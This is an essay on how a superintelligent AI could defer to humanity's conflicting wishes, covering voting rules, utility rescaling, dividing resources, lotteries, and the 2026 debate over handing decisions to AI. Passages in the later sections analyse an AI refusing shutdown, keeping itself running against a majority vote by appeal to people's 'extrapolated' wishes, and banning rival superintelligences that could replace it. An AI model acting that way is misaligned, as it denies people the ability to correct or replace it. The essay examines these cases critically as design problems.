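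He also gives more weight to wishes backed by stronger emotions or a more settled philosophy. He doesn't say how to compare one person's strength of feeling with another's.

Today's language models mostly learn from comparisons that don't record how strongly people hold their preferences. Their standard training ranks answers by Borda score, as mentioned earlier, and An and Du (2026) describe this training as a hidden voting rule in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*. If a person's best option earns three points and their worst earns none, this rule picks B in the ten-person example, with 21 points to A's 19.5. That is a good result, but as under majority rule, it doesn't depend on the size of N's loss.

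Doing better is difficult because a person's choices don't show how strong their preferences are compared with other people's. Economists can assign numbers to Alice's options that match all her choices, including choices between lotteries, but the unit is arbitrary. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* notes that these numbers give no meaning to the claim that Alice prefers coffee to tea twice as strongly as Bob prefers beer to vodka. If someone divided all of N's numbers by ten, N's members would make the same choices, but A's total would rise from −30 to 51 and A would win.

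Reading everyone's brain might help compare how strongly people feel, since similar brains probably produce similar feelings. But somebody would still have to decide whether equal signals in two brains should count equally, and that decision would be harder for people with unusual brains and for digital minds.

### Three ways to rescale

Another solution is to rescale everyone's numbers by the same recipe before adding them up.

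- Equal range sets each person's worst option at 0 and best at 1. Dhillon and Mertens (1999), in *Relative Utilitarianism*, show that this follows from weakened versions of Arrow's conditions.
- Equal variance gives everyone's numbers the same spread across all the options. *Statistical normalization methods* defends it as the most plausible way to give everyone an equal say.
- Max-mean, which *Intertheoretic utility comparison examples* describes, makes the gap between a person's average option and their best one the same for everybody.

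The table shows the totals in the ten-person example, measured from the default.

| Option | Original numbers | Equal range | Equal variance | Max-mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −30 | **+3.4** | **+10.1** | +1.2 |
| B | **+35** | +2.3 | +6.0 | +4.4 |
| C | +28 | +2.6 | +7.0 | **+5.1** |

Equal range and equal variance both select A, which takes N's land. Equal range counts a gain of 10 for a member of M as 1, the maximum for anyone, and a loss of 30 for a member of N as 0.88. M's six members then outweigh N's three, much as they do under majority rule. Max-mean is also meant to treat people equally, but it selects C, which protects N's land.

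Rescaling also depends on the list of options, as Dhillon and Mertens accept. Suppose the AI adds an option that would make each member of M worse off by 90 and leave everyone else as they are. Nobody would choose it, but it stretches M's range from 10 to 100, so M's gain from A counts a tenth as much as before. Under equal range, C now wins. An AI that writes the list can therefore change how much anyone's wishes count.

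*Intertheoretic utility comparison* looks for a principled way to compare utilities and finds no method clearly better than the rest. It adds that every method of this general kind rewards lying, except those that let one person decide everything. An AI that could read minds would catch the liars, but some of the worst results come from people who report their preferences honestly.

### One person who outvotes billions

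In *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, Cederborg imagines someone who gives the highest value to exactly one outcome and the lowest to every other. If everyone's values are scaled to have equal variance, this person outvotes billions of ordinary people.

If there are n options and the purist values one at 1 and the rest at 0, the spread (standard deviation) of these values is about 1/√n. Rescaling the spread to 1 makes the favoured option worth about √n. For an ordinary person who finds half the options good and half bad, the rescaled gap between good and bad is only 2. The purist therefore outvotes 8.3 billion such people if √n is more than 16.6 billion, which requires n to be more than about 2.8 × 10²⁰. A superintelligence that considered every combination of 68 yes-or-no choices would have more options than that.

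The purist wins even if everyone else thinks the outcome is the worst possible. Cederborg expects the purist to use this power to have the AI replaced by one that obeys the purist alone. Nearly everyone else would be fairly content with many replacements and would hate many others, so their influence is divided among many options.

Equal variance was also meant for a person unsure which moral theory is right, and the problem hardly arises in that case. With ten possible actions, a theory that approved only one of them could outweigh one ordinary theory but not two.

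Purists are probably very rare, but milder cases aren't so strange. Someone satisfied by only one option in 10,000, perhaps because their religion prescribes nearly every detail of life, would count for as much as 50 ordinary people. Equal range avoids this, since nobody's preference can count for more than 1. Max-mean has a similar flaw, because it favours people who are content with everything except one option. With 34 yes-or-no choices, one such person could block that option even if everyone else in the world wanted it.

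Equal variance can also go wrong over a series of decisions. With only two options, it gives everyone the same gap between them, so it becomes majority rule. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cal face three proposals, each of which gives two of them 1 and takes 5 from the third, with a different loser each time. Every proposal passes by two to one, and all three end up 3 worse off. Gustafsson makes this kind of objection about moral theories in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*. The AI can avoid the problem by rescaling once, over every combination of decisions it will ever face. But that makes the number of options enormous, which is what gives the purist so much power.

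### Intensity that people cultivate to win

*Comparing Utilities* points out that a group that adds up strengths of preference shouldn't reward members for claiming stronger ones. An AI that reads minds can ignore false claims, but members could still gain by making their preferences stronger. If M's members spent their evenings dwelling on N's land until A really was worth 16 to each of them, A would pass by 96 to 90.

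Their new longing is genuine, and they would suffer more than before if A failed, so a rule that maximizes the total has to count that longing. N's members could respond by brooding over their own loss. Both groups would then want the land more, and the losers would be more miserable.

A possible safeguard in Yudkowsky's proposal is that the AI would count only the desires that a person would want it to count. This would exclude a craving that someone is ashamed of, but not the desires of M's members, who cultivated them so that the AI would count them.

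The AI could instead use the strength of people's feelings on some fixed date, but it would then miss changes in the feelings of people who later had children or learned how farms treat animals. A better test might be whether someone would have cultivated the feeling if it had earned them no votes. A violinist's devotion to music would pass this test, but the feeling M cultivates in the evenings would not. Reformers are a harder case. Abolitionists worked hard to make people care more about slavery in order to win. They may differ from M because they gave people reasons that had nothing to do with winning, so the feeling would have survived an honest account of how it arose. The AI would have to judge this person by person, and many people have mixed motives.

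Stakes are harder to increase than intensity, since thinking constantly about a piece of land doesn't make anyone's life depend on it. But someone who hears that the AI plans to use a field can build a house there. The AI could disregard houses built after the announcement, although a child who grew up in one would have a real stake in staying.

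## Dividing resources or drawing lots

Weighted votes, like majority rule, produce one outcome for everybody. Sometimes people can instead divide what they have and let each person or community decide about its own part, or they can draw lots or take turns to settle whose wishes count this time.

### Nozick's framework for utopia

In the last part of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick asks you to imagine creating any world you like, with any people in it, but they may all leave and create worlds of their own. If you took most of what your neighbours produced, they would leave. A world lasts only if nobody in it can think of another they would rather live in that would also last.

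The nearest real equivalent is what Nozick calls the framework, a wide range of communities that people can join, if the members admit them, and leave when they wish. One community might share everything it produces equally, and anyone who came to prefer another principle would move. Nozick argues that people differ too much for any single community to suit them all, but with many to choose from, more people can come close to the life they want. *The Essential Robert Nozick* (Essential Scholars, 2023) describes this as the most utopia anyone can reasonably expect.

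The political theorist Chandran Kukathas developed a similar picture in *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003). He describes a society of many communities, each with its own norms, and accepts even very illiberal ones if people may leave them. According to Natural Rights Libertarian's *Has Nozick Failed to Give Us Utopia?*, Kukathas, unlike Nozick, denies that the framework is equivalent to a minimal state and thinks people could achieve such a utopia only outside one. An AI that deferred to every community would still have to stop them from attacking one another, so it would be acting as a state even if people didn't call it one.

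Nozick lists several ways the real world falls short of the imagined one. We can't create the companions we want, communities interfere with each other, moving is expensive, and some communities keep their members ignorant of the alternatives. A superintelligence could make moving cheap and tell everyone what the other communities are like, and it might be able to create the companions.

### A universe for each person

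In *Personal Universes* (2019), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy proposes giving each person a separate simulated universe, which an AI would keep adjusting to that person's extrapolated wishes. He splits the problem of aligning an AI with many people into learning each person's values, merging them, and building a system that acts on the result. Separate universes would make the merging unnecessary. Two people who accepted a common set of values could share a universe, with a "divorce" option if it didn't work out. A person could be a king in their own universe, and if the subjects weren't conscious, none of them would suffer.

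Yampolskiy claims that this is better for everyone except those who want other people's wishes to be less well satisfied. That exception includes not only malicious people but also the prude in Sen's example and anyone who wants to stop a neighbour from mistreating animals.

Other people would refuse because they want the real thing. Elsewhere in his book, Nozick imagined a machine that could give you any experience you chose. He argued that we wouldn't plug in for life, because we want to do things, not just feel as if we were. A mother may want to have dinner with her actual daughter, not a simulated one. Yampolskiy suggests that residents could forget they are in a simulation, so that their world doesn't feel unreal to them, but people with Nozick's objection would probably like that even less.

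Somebody also has to run the physical world. Yampolskiy leaves open how to guard the computers, how to divide their capacity among the universes, and how to stop people from sabotaging other people's universes.

### Making victims inside one's own share

*The ELYSIUM Proposal* (Roko, 2024) suggested something similar five years later. In the version discussed under that post, each person gets a personal utopia and an AI "Advocate" that acts on their extrapolated wishes. Baseline rules forbid unwanted torture and using a utopia as a weapon. Advocates may create new minds only if those minds would enthusiastically consent to being created.

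Cederborg replied with his example of Bob, who wants heretics punished. Bob's Advocate wants to hurt a heretic named Steve but is not allowed to touch him. So it identifies a person Steve could have become, who believes he has a duty to be created and would suffer terribly from causes inside his own mind. The Advocate creates many copies of this person. Each copy consents and nobody tortures any of them, but Steve sees them as versions of himself and is horrified.

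Nozick had faced the same difficulty. You could imagine a world full of people who want nothing more than to be your slaves, and none of them would leave. He therefore barred you from describing people in a way that you know will make them want to live in your world. He thought this was enough, because you can't exploit a consequence you don't know about. But a superintelligence could predict how much any person it designed would want to live anywhere, so Nozick's rule, taken literally, would stop it from creating anyone.

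Roko answered that the AIs enforcing the rules could be as capable as the Advocates. Cederborg pointed out that his own example already assumed perfect enforcement, since Bob's Advocate broke no rule. A better rule might give Steve a veto over anyone modelled on him, but Cederborg expects a clever AI to find a loophole in that rule too.

Roko next suggested a "cosmic block", under which Bob's Advocate wouldn't know that Steve exists. But Bob remembers Steve, so the AI would have to erase those memories, along with every conversation Bob had about him. Bob's Advocate would still want to find heretics. Roko also conceded that the Advocate might invent people of the kind Bob wants to punish.

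Roko also suggested letting anyone stop a computation in someone else's utopia by giving up as many resources as it uses, with both sides' resources then destroyed. Cederborg imagines ten people with modest needs who each own one share. They could give up nine shares to wipe out nine people they dislike, and live on a tenth of a share each. In the same way, a majority of 55 in a population of 100 could give up 45 shares to wipe out the other 45 people, and each of its members would keep about 18% of a share. Roko wanted to ban threats, but these attackers don't need any, because they would rather destroy resources they have no use for than leave their victims alone.

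If the enforcing AI applies fixed rules, Cederborg is probably right that an Advocate would get round them. An AI that judged each case could see what Steve's copies were for and refuse to allow them. But it would then need one view of harm for the whole of humanity, and Roko admits that there is no neat line between what is harmful and what is not. For example, someone might fill a utopia with people who are content to serve but whose lives would have been better elsewhere. Banning their creation would deny them a life they would have enjoyed.

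Cederborg would rather apply his filter on wishes about other people, so that Bob's Advocate never takes up the wish to punish Steve. The filter is also one rule for everybody, and no individual could opt out of it.

### What people still have to decide together

In the ten-person example, division puts N's land out of M's reach, but H still hears B's machine through the wall. Effects that cross borders need common rules, and so does the right to leave. In *Hofer v. Hofer* (1970), Canada's Supreme Court held that men expelled from a Hutterite colony had no claim to its property, although they had worked there for years. The colony owned everything in common, as its faith required. If an AI guaranteed each person a share to take away, leaving would be easier, but communities like this would have to give up part of their land whenever someone left.

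Children don't choose the community they grow up in. Roko quotes the writer Scott Alexander's essay about an imaginary archipelago whose central government requires every child to take a class on the other communities and how to move to one. Some parents would see that class as an attack on their way of life. The class would also do little to help a six-year-old who needs a vaccine now.

Some goods can't be divided. Earth has one climate, and a farmer in Siberia may want it warmer while an islander in the Maldives wants it cooler. If billions of people moved into simulated universes, they could have any weather they liked. But if they kept their votes on Earth's climate, they would be voting on weather they never felt. If they lost their votes, the few who stayed would decide the state of the planet for anyone who later wanted to return.

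### Shares for people not yet born

If the AI divides resources equally, someone also has to decide who gets a share. A commenter on *everything is okay*, a short story about life in an AI-run utopia, calls the rules for creating descendants the most important question for any such plan.

Suppose every newborn receives a share of resources equal to everyone else's. If a group of a million people doubled every 25 years while the rest of humanity stayed the same size, the group would number 8.2 billion after 325 years and own about half of all resources. Digital people could multiply that much in an afternoon by copying themselves. Yampolskiy mentions copying a person at several points in their life and giving each copy its own universe, so one owner could claim a share for every copy they made.

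Suppose that only people alive on a certain day receive shares. About 360,000 babies are born every day, and those born the day after would have only what their parents gave them. If each couple in one family had four children, each generation would inherit half as much per person as the last, and after ten generations each descendant would own 1/1,024 of a share. If each couple in another family had one child, the only child in the tenth generation would own 1,024 shares, about a million times as much.

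The AI could require parents to set aside a minimum share for each child they have. That would stop people from multiplying their claims and protect the children from having nothing. But people who had spent their own shares would not be allowed to have children.

### Trade after division

Equal shares don't stay equal once people trade them. If nine-tenths of people each sold 90% of their share to the other tenth, perhaps in return for a comfortable life, the buyers would own 91% of everything. Everyone involved might be pleased with the bargain, but the sellers' grandchildren might be unhappy to inherit so little.

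Trade can also move each resource to the person who wants it most. *Stratified Utopia* describes a future built on this principle and puts its likelihood at about 5%. A commenter objects that some people's utopias make one another worse off, so owners may also want payment for not building something.

Trade works badly for goods that everyone values a little and nobody can keep to themselves. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) gives an example with 10 billion people who own $10,000 each. They can spend it on basic needs (x), on simulations of themselves that nobody else values (y), or on something they all value slightly, such as new civilisations full of happy people. If g is what everyone together spends on those civilisations, each person's value is

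√x + 0.025y + 0.000000000005g.

| How people spend | Basic needs | Private simulations | Shared good | Value to each person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separately | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 | 260 |
| By agreement | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion | 505 |

The agreement nearly doubles the value for everyone. But one person who kept spending privately while the rest honored the agreement would get a value of 755, so everyone is tempted to let the others pay. Forethought suspects that this problem would remain even if a superintelligence made contracts easy, and recommends spreading power widely under a government that can tax people for the shared goods they vote for. The result depends on people's preferences. If they always spent a fixed fraction of their money on shared goods, an agreement that made those goods cheaper wouldn't lead them to spend any more. Where the example holds, though,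 people who had divided everything to avoid a collective choice would have a strong reason to return to one.

### Drawing a ballot at random

People can draw lots for something they can't divide. Under random dictatorship, everyone names their favourite option, and the AI picks one person at random and carries out that person's choice. The table adds H to the averages given earlier for M and N, which came from the parliamentary version of CEV with this draw as the fallback.

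| Option drawn | Chance | Each of M | Each of N | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | +10 | −30 | 0 |
| B | 30% | +4 | +4 | −1 |
| C | 10% | +3 | +3 | +1 |
| Average | | +7.5 | −16.5 | −0.2 |

The average total is −4.7. That is better than A's −30, which majority rule would bring about for certain, but worse than doing nothing.

Nobody gains by lying under this rule, because your ballot matters only if the AI draws it, and then you get the top choice you marked on it. Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, proved that few rules have this property. He considered every rule that takes voters' rankings, with no ties allowed, and gives each option a probability of winning. If no voter can ever gain by misreporting, the rule must be a lottery over simpler rules, each of which either counts only one person's ballot or lets only two fixed options win.

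For instance, the AI could draw two options at random and hold a majority vote between them. With doing nothing as a fourth option in the ten-person example, A would win three of the six possible pairings, B two and C one. But if the AI drew two options that everybody hated, the group would get one of them. Gibbard showed that if there are at least three options and a rule must never choose one that everyone ranks below another, the only rules left are lotteries that pick one person to decide. If everyone has the same chance of being picked, the rule is called random dictatorship.

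Gibbard called such schemes unattractive and concluded that ruling out strategic voting requires giving up too much. His result also assumes that no voter is indifferent between options. *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences* (2015) proves that once voters can be indifferent, no version of random dictatorship is both efficient and safe from strategic voting.

A superintelligence that could read minds would have less reason to worry about people lying. A lottery would still have an advantage over weighted votes, because people couldn't improve their odds by cultivating stronger feelings. But a lottery, like majority rule, ignores the size of N's loss.

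### Making compromise the stable outcome

A lottery can miss an option that everyone would prefer to the lottery itself. Suppose Ann and Ben each value their own favourite at 10 and the other's at 0, and a compromise is worth 7 to both. A draw gives each 5 on average. Jobst Heitzig and Forest Simmons proposed a remedy in *Some Chance for Consensus* (2012). Each voter fills in two ballots, one naming a compromise and one naming a favourite. If all the compromise ballots name the same option, it wins. Otherwise the AI draws one of the favourites.

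If Ben names the compromise, Ann gets 7 by naming it too and 5 by refusing, because refusing leads to the draw. Ben also does better by naming it if Ann does, so both are willing to settle and neither can get more by holding out.

This works when the draw is bad for everyone. In the ten-person example, M's members do better under the draw than under B, so they would refuse to name B. Among 8.3 billion people, a single refusal would also trigger the draw, and the people most likely to refuse would be those hoping for an outcome the rest would dread.

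### Lotteries and permanent minorities

In *Democracy, Political Equality, and Majority Rule* (2010), the political philosopher Ben Saunders defends random dictatorship, which he calls lottery voting. He argues that democracy requires decisions to respond to people's wishes, and political equality requires everyone to have an equal chance of influence, but that neither requires the larger side to win.

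Suppose three-quarters of a town care only about cost and a quarter care only about beauty, and they face four decisions about trees and streets. Under majority rule, the first group wins all four. If the town tosses a coin each time, the second group wins two on average, which is more than its proportional share. Lottery voting gives the second group one on average. It still loses all four about 32% of the time, but over 40 decisions the chance that it never wins falls to about one in 100,000.

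Saunders adds that lottery voting gives people more reason to persuade one another. Under majority rule, a party with 60% support has already won and can stop talking to its opponents, whereas under lottery voting every convert improves its chances. He claims only that democrats need some further argument for majority rule, not that lotteries are always better, and he thinks the case for lotteries is strongest where there is a permanent minority. In the ten-person example, lottery voting raises N's chance of keeping its land from zero to 40%.

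### One draw for everything

Lottery voting is fair because it is repeated. Over 100 decisions, the lovers of beauty would win between 17 and 33 about 95% of the time. If the town instead settled its appearance for ever with one draw, they would have a 25% chance of getting everything and would otherwise get nothing. Most people would much rather have a quarter of the streets for certain, so dividing a resource is better than drawing lots when division is possible.

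Drawing lots in many regions at once could also average out the results, without waiting for repeated draws over time. If 100 regions each drew a ballot on whether to release a gene that dies out after a few generations, the share of regions releasing it would roughly match the share of people worldwide who favor release. A gene that spreads everywhere allows only one draw, and no later draw can make up for its result.

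If a draw decides enough, its winner might also choose to end all later draws. If the person drawn most wants the AI to obey them alone, random dictatorship would become ordinary dictatorship. To prevent this, the designers would have to limit the options a ballot can name, which is a collective choice about what to rule out for everyone.

Drawing lots also gives rare extremists a chance to win. If one person in a million would have the AI end humanity, the risk in a single draw is small, but with a thousand draws a year, one of them would more likely than not win within 700 years. Saunders allows for excluding groups such as the Ku Klux Klan because what they want is unjust, not because they are few. An AI could exclude options like these from the ballot, but it would need a list of them, as it would for rights that no majority may override.

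### Taking turns

A rota would let the minority win some decisions without relying on luck. If the lovers of beauty alternated with the rest of the town, they would win half the decisions, which is more than their share, so a proportional rota would give them one in four. Saunders notes that a majority can't easily arrange this by voting, because even members who are willing to let the minority win some decisions have no way to agree on who should switch sides and when. A superintelligence could keep track of whose turn it is.

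An AI might also build the proportions into one fixed rule that people can inspect. *The End Justifies the Mean* (Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) studies rules that score each option by a weighted sum of its features, as a city might score building plans on cost, height and greenery. Every voter has their own weights, but the AI needs one set for all its decisions. Baharav and colleagues call a rule proportional if, over many decisions, a group making up 40% of the population agrees with at least 40% of the rule's comparisons between two options.

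Averaging everyone's weights fails this test. If 60% of people have weights exactly opposite to those of the other 40%, the average points the majority's way, and the minority loses every comparison. Baharav and colleagues propose the angular mean, which treats each set of weights as a direction and picks the direction with the smallest total of squared angles to everyone's. In this case it minimises

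0.6θ² + 0.4(180 − θ)²,

where θ is its angle in degrees from the majority's direction. The answer is 72°. If options vary equally in every direction, two sets of weights at an angle θ agree on a share (180 − θ)/180 of comparisons. The majority therefore agrees with the rule 60% of the time, and the minority, at 108°, agrees 40% of the time.

The rule achieves this in an odd way. Because the two groups' preferences are exact opposites, turning 72° away from the majority means giving most of the weight to a feature that neither group cares about. In effect, the rule holds a 60:40 draw that uses this feature as its source of randomness. The draw isn't quite fair, because the majority usually wins when two options differ greatly on what the groups dispute. If the differences follow a bell curve, the minority wins 40% of the comparisons but only about 35% of what is at stake in them.

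The guarantee is also weak for small groups. H, as a tenth of the population, is guaranteed to agree with at least 10% of the rankings, but would agree with about half of them if the AI decided each one by coin toss.

Baharav and colleagues tested the rule on people's views about self-driving cars, kidney patients and food donations. Most participants had such similar weights that every method did about equally well. The results differed clearly only when the researchers limited the data to the two features that divided people most. In the kidney data, averaging then gave the worst-served person 0.3 times their entitlement, while the angular mean gave 3.3 times. But with 404 voters, each person is entitled to agree with the rule on only about 0.25% of comparisons, so even under the angular mean that person disagreed with it more than 99% of the time.

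No fixed rule of this kind can be proportional within every batch of decisions, because sometimes the options in a batch differ almost only on what the groups dispute, and then one side loses every comparison. A rule that adapts can do better. For example, Proportional Sequential Borda reduces voters' weight as they get their way, and comes within one comparison of everyone's entitlement in every batch.

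All these results concern the number of comparisons, but some comparisons matter far more than others. A proportional rule would let N get its way at least three times in ten, but N could still lose the decision on whether to clear its land.

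## What counts as overriding humanity under each rule

If the AI follows a proportional rule and N still loses its land, N's members will say the AI overrode them, and M's will say it followed the rule. The two groups are using different standards, because each deference rule defines overriding people differently.

### Three meanings of overriding

Under majority rule, the AI overrides people if it chooses one option when more of them prefer another available option to it than prefer it to that other option. Under the unanimity rule, it overrides them if it changes the default while anyone objects. Under the limited veto, it overrides a person if it does something to their body, mind, home or way of life that they have refused. The table applies these definitions to the ten-person example, with H living beside B's noisy machine.

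| What the AI does | Majority rule | Unanimity rule | Limited veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Overrides M, who would win a vote for A | Overrides all ten, who all prefer C | Overrides nobody |
| A | Overrides nobody | Overrides N | Overrides N |
| B | Overrides M and H, who prefer A | Overrides H | Overrides H |
| C | Overrides M, who prefer A | Overrides nobody | Overrides nobody |

Every row contains at least one override, so the AI can't escape the charge by choosing carefully, or by doing nothing.

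Refusing to act can count as overriding under all three rules, but in different circumstances. Under majority rule, it counts whenever most people want the AI to act. Under the unanimity rule, it counts if everyone wants the same thing and the AI treats a unanimous wish as an instruction. If the AI treats the wish only as permission, it can leave C undone without overriding anyone, unless the default is something other than an idle AI, as in the drought. Under the limited veto, the AI overrides a person by refusing to stop, for example when a patient tells it to switch off a breathing machine or a householder tells it to take its sensors out of the walls.

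The rules also differ about who can complain. Under majority rule the AI can override only a majority, so N has no complaint about losing its land. Under the other two rules it can override a single person, though it sounds odd to say that it overrode humanity when nine people out of ten got what they wanted. People who fear an AI overriding humanity usually imagine it acting against everyone, which counts as overriding humanity under all three rules, but the rules give different results when the AI sides with some people against others.

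### Four cases

| What the AI does | Majority rule | Unanimity rule | Limited veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cures ageing for people who ask | Deference if most people favour the offer. If most oppose it, perhaps for fear of a crowded planet, treating even one willing patient overrides them. | Overriding. Among billions of people someone will object, such as an impatient heir. | Deference, because the treatment touches only people who asked for it. Treating someone who declined would be overriding. |
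| Stops a genocide that most people in the state support | Overriding if only the state's citizens vote. Deference if all of humanity votes and most people want the killing to stop. | Overriding, because the killers object. | Deference if the AI shields victims who want protection. Holding the killers down overrides them, unless attackers lose their veto. |
| Forbids anyone to build a rival superintelligence | Deference for as long as most people support the ban. | Overriding, because the would-be builders object. | Mostly deference, since a rival would affect everyone. Searching the builders' homes or reading their minds would be overriding. |
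| Shuts itself down because 51% of people ask | Deference. Refusing would be overriding. | If the default is a running AI, shutting down overrides the 49%. If it is a world without the AI, one objector is enough to require a shutdown. | Unclear. Patients whom its machines keep alive could say that switching off does something to their bodies. |

The genocide case shows that majority rule must specify who votes. If 30 million people in a state of 50 million support the killing, they are 60% of the state and 0.4% of humanity. Letting the whole world vote solves this case, but a world majority that can stop a genocide could also rewrite the same state's school curriculum. The designers would have to decide who votes on which matters.

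Under the unanimity rule, an AI would be at fault for stopping the killing but not for watching it happen. This is the most extreme form of the objection about harmful inaction, and a good reason not to use unanimity as a complete account of what an AI may do.

The ban on rivals is unusual because it protects the AI's own position. Building another superintelligence may be the only way for people to replace one they no longer want. A ban with 90% support today could override a majority in 30 years, and by then the AI may be the only one able to count how many people still support it. As a safeguard, the ban could lapse every few years unless people renewed it in a vote that the AI didn't run. But a lapse could let someone build a rival that nobody could ever remove.

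Shutdown is difficult for a similar reason. People can usually switch an AI back on, but they can't bring back the patients who died while it was off, so a rule that requires more consensus for irreversible actions might favour refusing to shut down. Yet once billions of people rely on a superintelligence, any shutdown would kill someone. If that were enough to justify refusing, the AI could refuse every shutdown request.

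### Consent from people who are saying no

The entries in the table assume that the AI counts what people say. If it counts extrapolated wishes instead, many entries can change. Suppose 51% of people vote to shut the AI down, but it estimates that only 40% would still want this if they knew more and had thought longer. It keeps running and describes this as deferring to the majority, though to the people who voted it would look like an AI that had stopped obeying them.

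Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) includes a way for humanity to reject the AI, but it too depends on people's extrapolated wishes. Yudkowsky writes that if those wishes were against the whole arrangement, the AI would replace itself with something people wanted or shut down in an orderly way. A vote by living people wouldn't trigger this unless the AI predicted that they would stand by their vote. He adds that if people's wishes prove too chaotic to extrapolate, a young AI should leave the question open rather than guess, and call a programmer, suspend itself or shut down.

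Yudkowsky also describes how far an extrapolated wish can be from the person who supposedly has it. At a short distance, the person would readily agree with the wish if someone explained it. At a medium distance, they would need a long education before agreeing. At a long distance, they would find the wish incomprehensible.

When an AI extrapolates only a short distance from what a person currently wants, it can check the result by explaining it and asking again. If the person then agrees, the AI has their stated consent and no longer needs the extrapolation. When the distance is long, nobody can check the AI's claim, and the person's refusal is the only evidence people have. So the claim that someone really consents is easiest to test when the AI doesn't need to rely on it. Even then, the test is weak if the AI could persuade the person to agree to anything.

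A possible compromise is to let extrapolated wishes add refusals but never cancel them. The AI would then act on a person only if they said yes and would not regret it on reflection. It wouldn't help Fred to kill Steve, even if Fred asked it to. It also wouldn't treat a patient who refused, even if it was sure the patient would later be grateful, so some patients would die because they mistakenly refused treatment. The compromise doesn't settle whether to shut the AI down when some people refuse to let it continue and others refuse to let it stop.

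### Choosing the rule

People who disagree about the deference rule need a rule for choosing one, and then a rule for choosing that rule. In *Choosing How to Choose*, Barbera and Jackson (2000) credit Buchanan and Tullock with first raising this regress for constitutions, and say the pair then avoided it by concentrating on full consent.

The ten-person example shows why the regress matters. Suppose the ten people must choose one of three rules, knowing that majority rule will bring A, unanimity C and weighting by stakes B. If they choose by majority, M's six votes select majority rule. If unanimity is already in force, N blocks a switch to majority rule and H blocks a switch to weighting by stakes, so unanimity stays. If votes count in proportion to stakes, weighting by stakes wins, because B beats both A and C. In each case they end up with the rule they started with, so whoever picks the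 starting rule decides what happens to N's land.

Yudkowsky would treat the first rule as a starting procedure that people can replace, so the programmers don't have to get it exactly right. He concedes that different starting points might lead to different stable end points, as they do among the ten, or might all lead to nearly the same one. He suggests that the AI could survey the possible starting points to see whether one clearly stands out.

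The first rule also has to be easy enough to replace, so Yudkowsky wanted strong agreement, short of "unrealistic unanimity", to be enough to rewrite everything. But such an agreement could also abolish whatever protects the people outside it. If nine of the ten were enough, they could remove H's protection and have B. Whatever threshold the designers choose will favour either the people who want to keep the first rule or the people who want to escape it.

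### Rules that would vote for themselves

Barbera and Jackson ask which voting rules would survive a vote held under those same rules. In their model, a group decides between the status quo and a change, and a rule is the number of votes that a change needs. Members don't yet know which changes will come up, but each member knows their own probability of favouring one. A rule that requires s votes is self-stable if, for every alternative rule, fewer than s members prefer the alternative.

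If all members are equally likely to favour change, majority rule is self-stable, even if that likelihood is very low. Each member is more likely to be on the larger side than the smaller one, so each wants the larger side to win.

In a divided group, majority rule may not be self-stable. In one of their examples, six people have a 99% chance of favouring any given change and four have a 1% chance. The six would most like a requirement of four votes and the four would most like eight. Majority rule needs six votes, so the six can use it to lower the requirement to four. The other four then have enough votes to raise it again. Only requirements of seven and eight are self-stable, since the six can't change them alone.

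Sometimes a group would vote to replace any voting rule it had. Among five people whose chances of favouring change are 1/2, 1/2, 1/2, 3/8 and 3/16, four would vote to lower a four-vote requirement to three, and three would then vote to lower it to two. Once only two votes are needed, the other two people have enough to raise the requirement back to three.

A separate rule for amendments solves this problem, and Barbera and Jackson prove that some self-stable constitution of this kind always exists. The amendment rule has to be harder to satisfy than the ordinary rule. California used to require a two-thirds vote for school bonds, but voters could change that requirement by a simple majority, and in 2000, 53.4% of them voted to lower it to 55%. A nine-tenths requirement would be just as weak if a bare majority could amend it.

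Self-stability is a weak requirement, though. If amendments require unanimity, any ordinary rule survives as long as it is one person's favourite, because that person will never vote to replace it. Barbera and Jackson say they are asking which constitutions last, not which are better.

They also show that once people know which side of the coming vote they are on, they can't change the rule to alter the result, because the people who benefit from the current rule always have enough votes to keep it. A superintelligence that predicted everyone's wishes could put humanity in that position permanently. This is a reason to choose the deference rule early, while people don't know which groups it will favour.

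### Where the rules agree

Another response to the regress is to act only where different rules give the same answer. But requiring the AI to satisfy all three would amount to the unanimity rule, because a proposal that some people want and nobody objects to also beats the default in a vote and violates no one's veto.

If an action had to satisfy only two of the three rules, the AI could do whatever a majority supports and no personal veto forbids. In the ten-person example, A fails, and B passes only if H merely dislikes how the neighbours will live. In the four cases, the AI could offer the cure for ageing if most people approved, and it could shield the victims of the genocide if the whole world voted. It could also ban rival superintelligences, as long as it did not search homes.

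Many people would find these results reasonable because they resemble a democracy with a bill of rights. But the method is a majority vote among three rules, and someone had to choose those rules. If the list had two kinds of unanimity rule and one majority rule, hardly anything would pass.

### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

In November 2026 these questions became a public quarrel about "handover", the idea that people should entrust the direction of their future to AI. On 11 November, in *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) described how common the idea was among people building AI in San Francisco. She asked when most of humanity would get to consent, and doubted that democracy would mean much after a handover.

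Teslo discusses Scott Alexander's essay *Against Against Handover*, which describes several forms handover could take. She understands him to favour the fifth, which he calls "God". If people built a godlike AI and were satisfied that it was fully aligned, he would rather let it choose a direction for itself and for humanity. They could ask it to "please arrange the world as you see fit".

No deference rule governs the AI after that request, so consent matters only for the request itself. If the AI must satisfy only the staff of one company, a few thousand people could decide for everyone. If a majority of humanity must agree, a majority could authorise the handover in one vote, but a later majority could regain control only if the AI chose to return it. Under the unanimity rule, Teslo's objection alone would stop the handover. Under the limited veto, people could hand over decisions about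 their own lives but not about anyone else's.

Teslo asks about "most of humanity", which suggests majority rule. But a single vote might not satisfy her, since she also wants democracy to mean something afterwards.

On 25 November, Mills reported for the news site Axios that executives at rival companies were pushing back against a common view inside Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Her sources described this as the view that humanity should surrender some decision-making power to superintelligent AI. Some employees had come to agree that people would, and in many cases should, safely hand over authority. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had often publicly supported human control, and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

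Mills also listed Amodei's remark in February that society would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI. Amodei had also said that in many cases people would want to stay in charge even if they made worse decisions, and an AI that let them do so would be deferring in the full sense.

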